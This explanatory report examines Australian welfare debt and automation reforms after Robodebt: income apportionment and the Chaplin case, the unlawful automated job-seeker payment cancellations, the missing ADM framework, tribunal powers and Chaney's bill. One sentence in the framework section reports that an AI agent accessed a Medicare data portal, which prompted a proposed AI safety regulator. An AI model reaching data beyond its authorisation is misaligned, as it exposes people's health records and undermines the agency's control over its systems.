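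### How income apportionment worked

Even people who supplied all their payslips could receive an unlawfully calculated debt. From the early 1990s until December 2020, the government used a method called income apportionment. It spread the wages on a payslip evenly over the days the payslip covered, then counted each day's share as income in the benefit fortnight that included that day.

For example, a payslip might cover Monday to Sunday while the benefit fortnight ends on the Wednesday. If someone earned $70 in a single Saturday shift, apportionment would assign $10 to each day. $30 would then count towards the earlier fortnight and $40 towards the later one, even though the person did all the work in the later fortnight.

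Suppose this person was on the invented benefit used earlier, also earned $200 in the earlier fortnight, had no other wages in the later one and reported everything correctly. They were due $450 for the earlier fortnight and $500 for the later one. Apportionment raises the earlier fortnight's income to $230, which reduces that fortnight's benefit to $435, so they appear to owe $15.

The method could also favour the recipient. If the Saturday shift paid $210 and was their only work in either fortnight, they were due $445 in the later fortnight. Apportionment leaves $120 in that fortnight and moves $90 to the earlier one, where it is below the free area. The recipient then appears to have been due $490 in the later fortnight, which would hide $45 of any overpayment.

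Apportionment usually produced smaller errors than averaging because it spread wages only over the period on a payslip, while averaging could spread them over a whole year. Apportionment was still unlawful because the Act allowed the government to spread wages only within a single benefit period of up to 14 days. Rudge and O'Donovan (2026), in *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts*, suggest that the government wanted to stop people from delaying their pay until a later fortnight.

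The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* gives a different reason, describing apportionment as a genuine misinterpretation of the law, used when Centrelink lacked details of the days and hours people had worked. But Services Australia's sampling found apportionment in 399 of 420 recalculated debts, regardless of how accurate the earnings information was. Rudge and O'Donovan note that the Ombudsman also found cases where officers had confirmed when the person earned the money but apportioned it anyway.

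DSS estimates that apportionment affected up to 1.7 million people between September 2003 and December 2020, with debts of about $2.9 billion. Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) gives higher figures of up to 3 million people and $4.4 billion. These may include earlier years, since the government accepts that apportionment was unlawful from 2003 but has not conceded the earlier period. Both estimates of the number of people affected are far higher than the roughly 433,000 who had averaged debts.

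These totals are the full value of the debts, not the amount by which apportionment inflated them. When Services Australia recalculated a sample by counting wages in the fortnight people received them, the total fell by about 7 per cent. The 7 per cent is a net figure, so some individual debts would have changed by more. According to Gallagher and Plibersek, up to a third of the people affected had a lower debt because of apportionment.

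### The test case and the 2025 Act

The government conceded in August 2023 that apportionment was unlawful. The Ombudsman published one report on the problem that month and another in December. By late 2023 DSS had paused the recovery and review of most potentially affected debts. It proposed to recalculate those debts by counting wages in the fortnight a person received them if nobody could establish when the person had earned them.

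Matthew Chaplin's case tested that proposal. While studying in 2014–15, he received $2,804.02 in Youth Allowance and worked casual shifts at a grocery store. He reported his wages after tax when he should have reported them before tax. The tribunal accepted that he had not meant to receive more than his entitlement. ATO data revealed the difference in 2019, and he received a notice for a debt of $911.98. His weekly payslips showed his hours but not the days he had worked, and his employer had not kept a record of them.

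The tribunal first ruled in January 2024 that apportionment was lawful but that DSS's new method was not. The ruling contradicted the government's concession, so DSS appealed. A second tribunal panel set the debt at $806.16 but decided that casual workers earn their wages only when the pay period ends. DSS said it would not adopt that interpretation.

In July 2025 the Full Federal Court held that casual workers earn wages when they do the work. Two of the three judges still allowed the Department of Social Services (DSS) to assign wages to the fortnight when the worker received them if the date of the work was unknown. Justice Kennett disagreed. He thought an officer should not demand an amount without being satisfied that the government had overpaid it, which is close to Carney's argument from *McDonald*. After the ruling, DSS (2025) announced that it would resume assessing wages from before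 7 December 2020.

The High Court of Australia unanimously dismissed Chaplin's appeal on 17 June 2026. The court's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026) summarises the rule. If a decision-maker is satisfied that someone received wages before 7 December 2020 but cannot tell when that person earned them, the wages count in the benefit period when they were received.

The decision makes it harder to overturn an old debt by showing that the work dates are missing. It does not justify averaging, because a yearly ATO total shows neither the fortnight in which someone received their wages nor when they did the work.

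By then the Parliament of Australia had already changed the law. The December 2025 Act made past uses of apportionment valid, but it expressly excluded Robodebt averaging and listed all four versions of the program. For most benefits, officers who now assess wages from before 7 December 2020 must follow this order:

1. If they can identify the benefit period in which the person earned the wages, they count the wages in that period.
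2. If they can identify only the pay period, they apportion the wages across it.
3. If they can identify neither, they count the wages in the benefit period when the person received them.

An officer assessing payslips like Chaplin's would therefore use apportionment, although DSS had spent two years defending a different method in court. Chaplin's debt was $105.82 larger under apportionment than under that method.

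The government argued that recalculating potentially millions of debts would be expensive and would change most of them only slightly. That argument is stronger for apportionment than it would have been for averaging, because apportionment errors were usually smaller. Even so, Parliament let the government keep money from debts it had calculated unlawfully and left the people affected to apply for compensation.

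They can apply to the Income Apportionment Resolution Scheme for up to $600 for each eligible debt, according to a June 2026 statement by the secretary of DSS, Lye (2026). That maximum is well above the median affected debt of $330. But CSMC (2026), an organisation for single mothers, warns in a fact sheet that a payment does not cancel the debt and that Services Australia may ask people to start repaying it again. Applications close on 29 January 2027, or a year later for people in special circumstances. Victoria Legal Aid wants the government to contact everyone affected, since many may not know they can apply.

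### Debt recovery rules and the six-year limit

The affected debts were 19 years old on average when DSS commented on the Full Federal Court's ruling. The government can pursue debts that old because a 2016 law removed the six-year limit. The Royal Commission recommended restoring the limit (recommendation 18.2), reasoning that benefit recipients should be treated like other debtors.

The government accepted this only in principle in November 2023 and promised to consider time limits for both raising and recovering debts. In June 2026 there was still no limit on either, and Victoria Legal Aid was still calling for a six-year limit. It cited Chaplin's case in support, but a six-year limit would probably not have stopped his debt notice, which came about five years after his earliest wages. The limit would matter more for much older debts, depending on when the six years began.

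In Recommendation 18.1, the Commission said Services Australia should have a comprehensive debt recovery policy based on the guidelines that consumer regulators set for private collectors. It wanted the agency to stop recovering a debt while someone disputed it, unless the law expressly allowed recovery to continue. It also wanted staff to consider hardship and give people a proper chance to challenge a debt before recovery began. The government accepted the recommendation in full, but in its response it promised only to keep improving policy and practice. It did not commit to publishing a single policy or set a date for one.

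### Machine-learning trials

Services Australia has also explored machine learning for fraud and debt work. These uses were a "long, long way" from being ready for production, according to iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases*.

This kind of model could help staff choose which cases to check first. But even an accurate prediction that someone probably had a debt would not prove what their employer paid them in a particular fortnight. If the agency treated the prediction as proof, it would repeat Robodebt's legal error.

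### The automated penalties for job seekers

Since 2018 the government has used the Targeted Compliance Framework to suspend, reduce or cancel the payments of job seekers who miss compulsory tasks, such as appointments or job applications. The framework does not raise debts, but like Robodebt it relies on software to decide what happens to people's benefits, so it is a good test of what the government learned from that program. The Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, estimates that about one million people have to do such tasks, as reported in The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026).

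The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework, including its policy and computer system. Services Australia uses delegated powers to reduce or cancel payments. Private employment services, which the government pays to help people find work, decide whether some failures count against a job seeker. Services Australia could not fix the framework on its own, although people often call the penalties "Centrelink penalties".

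Job seekers receive demerit points for missing tasks without a valid reason. Those with five points may enter the Penalty Zone after checks on whether they can meet their obligations. In the Penalty Zone, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. After a third failure, their payment is cancelled and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

Before Parliament changed the law in April 2022, decision-makers had to apply these penalties to anyone who had persistently missed tasks without a reasonable excuse. Under the amended section 42AF(2), they "may" apply a penalty, but must first consider whether it suits the person's circumstances. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but attended that afternoon might not deserve to lose their payment.

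Nobody changed the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that a Services Australia officer still decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse and entered the decision. If the officer entered that there was no reasonable excuse, the system cancelled the payment immediately, leaving the officer no opportunity to consider whether to cancel it.

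DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers understood how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the amendment meant. The department told the Ombudsman that it had intended the amendment to reflect existing practice, so it had not planned any changes.

The agencies unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. They had the Royal Commission's report on Robodebt for the last year of that period. DEWR's secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024, but the system wrongly cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different section, 42AM. The Ombudsman criticised how long DEWR took to pause the cancellations after identifying the problem.

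Getting the money back could be difficult. Shepparton News reports that many people had to produce detailed historical documents, much as people had done to challenge Robodebt debts. Nick Espie, who heads a national Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander legal service, said 46 per cent of those affected were First Nations people (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*).

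Deloitte reviewed the whole computer system in June 2025 and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. According to the Ombudsman's summary, Deloitte found that the system was increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the policy or the law. In October 2025, as a precaution, DEWR paused decisions about people who refused work, according to its *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*.

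The Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, recommended closer oversight of decisions by employment services. DEWR accepted the recommendations addressed to it (*Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report*, 2025).

### The October 2026 resumption

DEWR restarted two powers on 26 October 2026:

| Section | What it allows | Status after 26 October 2026 |
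|---|---|---|
| 42AM | Cancelling payments if someone does not reconnect with employment services within four weeks | Resumed |
| 42AG(1)(a) | Suspending payments for refusing or not starting suitable work | Resumed |
| 42AF(2) | Reducing or cancelling payments for persistent failures | Paused until early 2027 |
| 42AG(1)(b) | Cancelling payments for refusing work | Paused until early 2027 |
| 42AH | Penalties related to becoming unemployed | Paused until early 2027 |

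The power used for the 964 cancellations was therefore still suspended. But section 42AM, which is back in use, can affect many more people. Advocates say the government cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules that returned in October.

DEWR's secretary, Simon Duggan, argued that the law requires the department to run the framework as Parliament enacted it. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026) promised to resume the remaining powers only once the department had tested its systems, improved guidance for decision-makers and added further safeguards, with people involved in key decisions. In October, DEWR also began inviting people to claim compensation, but anyone who lost money because of an incorrect cancellation can apply without an invitation.

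The Antipoverty Centre, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), Economic Justice Australia and other groups opposed the restart. They sit on DEWR's reference group for the framework and said the department had not answered their questions about whether the penalties were lawful. They also pointed out that people could wait more than three hours on the phone for help with a penalty. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that DEWR cited changes to the computer system and better staff training.

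Economic Justice Australia estimates that the government illegally cancelled about 310,000 people's payments. The Ombudsman's figure of 964 counts only cancellations under section 42AF(2), so the larger number must include other kinds of cancellation, and it depends on the group's view that those were unlawful too. Payment suspensions continued throughout the pause. In August 2025, ACOSS said they affected hundreds of thousands of people each quarter.

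The advocates' best argument concerns the Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules for using technology fairly in employment services. Parliament required DEWR's secretary to make these rules in 2022. DEWR drafted them, but after the Royal Commission reported on the dangers of automation, it postponed them so that they would match the government's wider work on automated decisions. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have adopted the rules and revised them later if necessary. DEWR consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 but restarted the two powers before finalising it.

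DEWR acted sooner than DHS had over Robodebt, pausing the cancellations without waiting for a court case. Its promise to involve people in decisions is less reassuring by itself, because an officer had taken part in each of the 964 cancellations and the software still acted before anyone considered whether the person should lose their payment.

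## Rules for automated government decisions since the Royal Commission

Australia still has no general law on how federal agencies may use automated decision-making (ADM). The Royal Commission made two recommendations on the subject in July 2023, and the government accepted both that November. In July 2026 it was still developing the rules.

### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

In recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider legislation creating "a consistent legal framework" for automation in government services. The Commission said that agencies using automated decision-making should give the people affected a clear path to a review. It also said agencies should disclose on their websites that they use automation, explain there in plain language how it works, and make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts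 to check.

A business rule is an instruction that a program follows, such as the OCI's rule to average the ATO figure if a person had not replied by the deadline. If DHS had published that rule in July 2016, welfare lawyers could have compared it with the fortnightly income test before the first OCI debt notice went out.

In Recommendation 17.2, the Commission asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The body would examine the technical side of a system and whether it was fair, unbiased and easy to use. The Commission did not list lawfulness, which is odd after Robodebt.

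Both recommendations use the word "consider", so the government could accept them in full without promising a law or an auditor. In its replies (pp. 21–22 of the response published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet), it committed to little more than considering the options. On p. 7 of the same document, it went further and committed to developing a comprehensive framework. It argued that automation can make services faster and cheaper, and that common rules would let agencies gain those benefits while keeping their decisions ethical, unbiased and open to review.

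### Why the report has 57 recommendations and the response 56

The Commission published 56 numbered recommendations and a final unnumbered one, which would repeal section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act. That section exempts Cabinet documents from release. Holmes also wanted officials to give a public-interest reason for keeping a Cabinet document confidential, rather than rely on its label.

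The government rejected this item because it thought ministers needed to be able to argue freely in private. By calling it a "closing observation" instead of a recommendation, the government could announce that it had accepted every recommendation, 49 in full and seven in principle, according to The Canberra Times' *Govt responds to robodebt royal commission*.

The exemption affects automated decision-making because Cabinet papers may be the only place an agency describes how a planned program will work. Releasing the 2015 Robodebt submission would have shown that the departments had told ministers no new law was needed, and a journalist or lawyer could have asked why. It would not have revealed the use of averaging, because Mark Withnell had removed the references to it.

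### The unfinished framework

The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a framework for automated decision-making between November 2024 and January 2025. It received 20 short survey responses and just over 40 submissions, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. In one submission, university researchers objected that the department had concentrated on legislation and neglected enforcement, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025).

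Work on the other recommendations moved faster. Dreyfus, Gallagher and Shorten reported in *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* in November 2024 that 28 were fully implemented. But btw.media reports that the government's next update, in March 2026, still listed the automated decision-making framework and audit work as ongoing.

In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead the framework, as one of five AI safety priorities (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). In November it proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). A regulator that covered only AI would not satisfy recommendation 17.2, because most government ADM follows simple fixed rules, as the OCI did.

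Until the framework exists, agencies work with general administrative law, a voluntary guide from the Ombudsman and whatever each statute allows. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts federal legislation, advises agencies that a computer system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision, and that the law should make a particular office-holder, such as a minister or department head, responsible for the result.

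Robodebt could have met both of those conditions under section 6A. OPC also advises agencies that need new authority for ADM to consult the Attorney-General's Department before asking for a bill, and to get its advice if the system may have to exercise judgement. This consultation might have helped more, but DHS never asked for a bill, so it would have depended on someone recognising that the program needed one.

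### What agencies tell the public

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees freedom-of-information and privacy law, checked in October 2025 whether an ordinary person could find out if an agency used automated decision-making (ADM). It identified 64 statutes with ADM provisions and 23 agencies that could use them. Its staff then searched each agency's website, AI statement and plan for publishing information. They did not ask the agencies what they used. If an agency disclosed nothing, they looked for outside evidence, such as media articles.

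OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, published in January 2026, sorts the agencies by what they disclosed:

| What the agency disclosed | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Its use of ADM and its policies for using it | 0 |
| Its use of ADM, but no policies | 4 |
| A reference to ADM that did not confirm its use | 9 |
| Nothing, although outside evidence suggested it used ADM | 1 |
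| Nothing, and the OAIC found no outside evidence of use | 9 |

The OAIC concluded that only two agencies were probably using ADM without disclosing it, although its detailed results mark three. It points out that an agency may have the power to use ADM without using it, so the figure of 19 agencies does not show that all of them were hiding systems.

The four agencies that disclosed using automated decision-making (ADM) were the ATO, Services Australia, the Department of Veterans' Affairs and the health department. None explained clearly how it used ADM. Services Australia did better than most, with a web page describing three broad types of automation and notices telling people which services might use it. But people reading a similar page in 2016 would have learned only that DHS used computers to make decisions, and not that it might estimate their fortnightly pay by dividing a year's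 pay by 26.

The OAIC believes the Freedom of Information Act already requires agencies to publish this information, because it is part of how they make decisions. Under section 10, an agency must not disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule if knowing about the rule would have let them lawfully avoid the disadvantage. This seems to apply to the casual security guard who confirmed his yearly income without knowing that DHS would average it.

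The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner recommended that agencies publish the types of automated decision-making they use, the decisions they use it for and their policies. It also proposed adding automated decision-making to its official guidelines. The Department of Education worried about the administrative work. The Attorney-General's Department (2026) asked whether agencies would have to publish the algorithms themselves, and warned that this could raise concerns about intellectual property, national security and fraud.

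The fraud concern is reasonable for a program that selects people for investigation, since a cheat who knew the thresholds could stay below them. It is much weaker for a rule that calculates a debt, because someone who knew about averaging could only have used that knowledge to send DHS their real fortnightly wages. The department's caution is important because the department is also writing the framework, and under recommendation 17.1 agencies should make their algorithms available.

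From 10 December 2026, changes to the Privacy Act will require privacy policies to disclose when a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. Carney notes that this may reveal that an agency uses automated decision-making but not how the system works.

### The new tribunal and the restored council

The government replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) in October 2024. It also restored the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body on administrative law that an earlier government had stopped funding. Welfare cases still follow the same basic route. A person must first seek an internal review, then can take the case to the tribunal for free and go on to a second tier without permission.

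The main changes concern what happens after the tribunal finds a problem. The ART can publish anonymised versions of important decisions, including those from the private first tier. Its president can send significant cases to a Guidance and Appeals Panel, whose rulings members other than judges must take into account. The president must also tell ministers, agencies and the council about any systemic problem in the tribunal's cases. An agency told of such a problem has three months to report to the council on what it has done.

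These powers could have given Carney's March 2017 ruling against averaging a much greater effect. The tribunal could have published his reasons and reported averaging as a systemic problem. DHS would then have had to explain itself by about the middle of that year. It could still have refused to stop averaging, because the council cannot order an agency to change anything.

Publication also depends on the tribunal choosing to use its power. According to figures Carney cites, it had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July 2025. It had finalised 4,358 such cases by the end of June. Second-tier hearings in these cases are no longer open to the public, so outsiders looking for patterns must rely on the small share of decisions that the tribunal publishes. In February 2026 Parliament also allowed the ART to decide more cases on written submissions alone (Robbie, 2026, *New laws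 give ART greater flexibility to decide cases without hearings*).

### Kate Chaney's bill

On 7 September 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to create the mandatory framework. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, she told Parliament that the government had accepted recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 but implemented neither.

Her main example was a tool that the government has required in aged care since November 2025. A human assessor interviews an older person and enters the answers, and the tool sets the person's level of funding. Every case therefore involved a person, whereas the OCI could raise a debt without anyone looking at the case. But assessors could not override the tool's result, even when someone whose health had declined was placed on a lower level of support. By July the department had received 834 requests for internal reviews, iTnews reported.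 By September the government had agreed to allow changes, but Chaney said they applied only to results that were "clearly incorrect".

She also pointed to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disability support. A government bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations" in the scheme, including decisions that require discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by iTnews that the bill needed much better safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review.

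Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, had set out her framework in March:

- Agencies would assess the risks of a system before using it.
- They would list their systems on a public register and publish how each one works, with few exceptions.
- They would tell people when ADM affected a decision about them, and explain the decision in plain English.
- For high-risk uses, a person would check the result and could change it.
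- People affected by high-risk uses could get a quick internal review, then an external one that could remake the decision without the tool.
- An independent body, such as the Ombudsman, would enforce the rules.

This goes beyond recommendation 17.1, under which agencies would publish general information on their websites but would not have to notify each person. Chaney also covers systems with fixed rules. The government's existing mandatory policy applies only to AI, so it would not cover another system like the OCI.

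Some of these safeguards would have done little against Robodebt. The bill would ban unlawful automation, but averaging was already unlawful and DHS insisted it was lawful. The right to override a result helps only if officers have reason to use it, and after 2017 DHS instructed its officers to average. The Ombudsman could already have challenged the program's legality but did not. The explanation is probably the most useful safeguard. If a debt notice had shown a year's pay divided into 26 equal amounts, many recipients would have seen the mistake immediately.

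Nearly 80 per cent of the 761 constituents who answered Chaney's survey wanted mandatory rules, but all of them came from one electorate, so the result is weak evidence of national opinion. The bill has poor prospects without government support. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), part of a website that tracks Parliament, records no progress after the day Chaney introduced it. Four of her five other bills listed there have dropped off the parliamentary agenda.

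### Carney's thought experiment

Carney (2026) tests the reforms by imagining a new welfare program with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. He also suggests a version that uses machine learning or a large language model. He removes the illegality because only the courts stopped Robodebt, on a point of law. He doubts that either program would have ended under the old system without a change of government. He then asks four questions about how people would fare under the new system.

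He first asks whether people would find out that a computer was making the decisions. They might learn that the agency used automated decision-making (ADM), but he expects its workings to stay secret, especially if the details were in Cabinet documents. A freedom-of-information request could confirm the use of ADM, but only if someone already suspected it.

People could have a decision reviewed, and Carney thinks the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) protects individuals fairly well. But he calculates that only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached the tribunal. Internal reviews discouraged people from appealing, as did the department's practice of delaying the formal decision they needed first.

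The third question is whether one person's success would lead to a correction for everyone. He gives the new system some credit here because the ART used its referral power for the first time in December 2024, over income apportionment. But the council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry. The tribunal never detected the unlawful cancellations of job seekers' payments, which began in 2022.

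Finally, Carney questions whether the government would fix a problem once it was exposed, since a program that saves money gives ministers and officials a reason to defend it. He cites the British government, which refused to redesign its Universal Credit benefit after similar findings about how it assigned people's earnings to payment periods. It argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

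He calls the overall result "worrying". He thinks the reforms are necessary but cannot correct mass errors by themselves, and he wants the government to consider new regulators that would examine systems before people complain.

His figure for tribunal reviews may be too low because it covers all 794,000 debts, including those calculated from people's real wages. But very few people appealed even by the Royal Commission's count, which found 545 cases in which the tribunal accepted or rejected averaging, about one for every 860 of the 470,000 debts marked for refund.

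A low rate of appeals would also matter less if agencies followed the rulings. Carney's first decision in 2017 identified the legal problem, and that ruling was enough for DHS to understand it. The reporting rules are meant to give a single ruling wider effect, and in 2026 the council completed a statement on how agencies should implement tribunal and court decisions. The government has also responded to some recent problems sooner than it did to Robodebt. It paused the recovery of apportioned debts and the job-seeker cancellations without a court order, although Carney considers the pause on cancellations very late. Both pauses happened while Robodebt was still a recent scandal, so they are weaker evidence of what a government would do in ten years.

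The experiment's harder problem is separating Robodebt's illegality from its other faults. The debts were unlawful because they lacked evidence, so any new program that raised debts without adequate evidence would probably be unlawful too, and people could challenge it in court. Parliament would have to authorise the faulty method to make such a program lawful.

Parliament did something close to that in December 2025, when it validated income apportionment a year after the tribunal reported the problem. The tribunal can still correct an officer's arithmetic, but it must apply the method Parliament chose.
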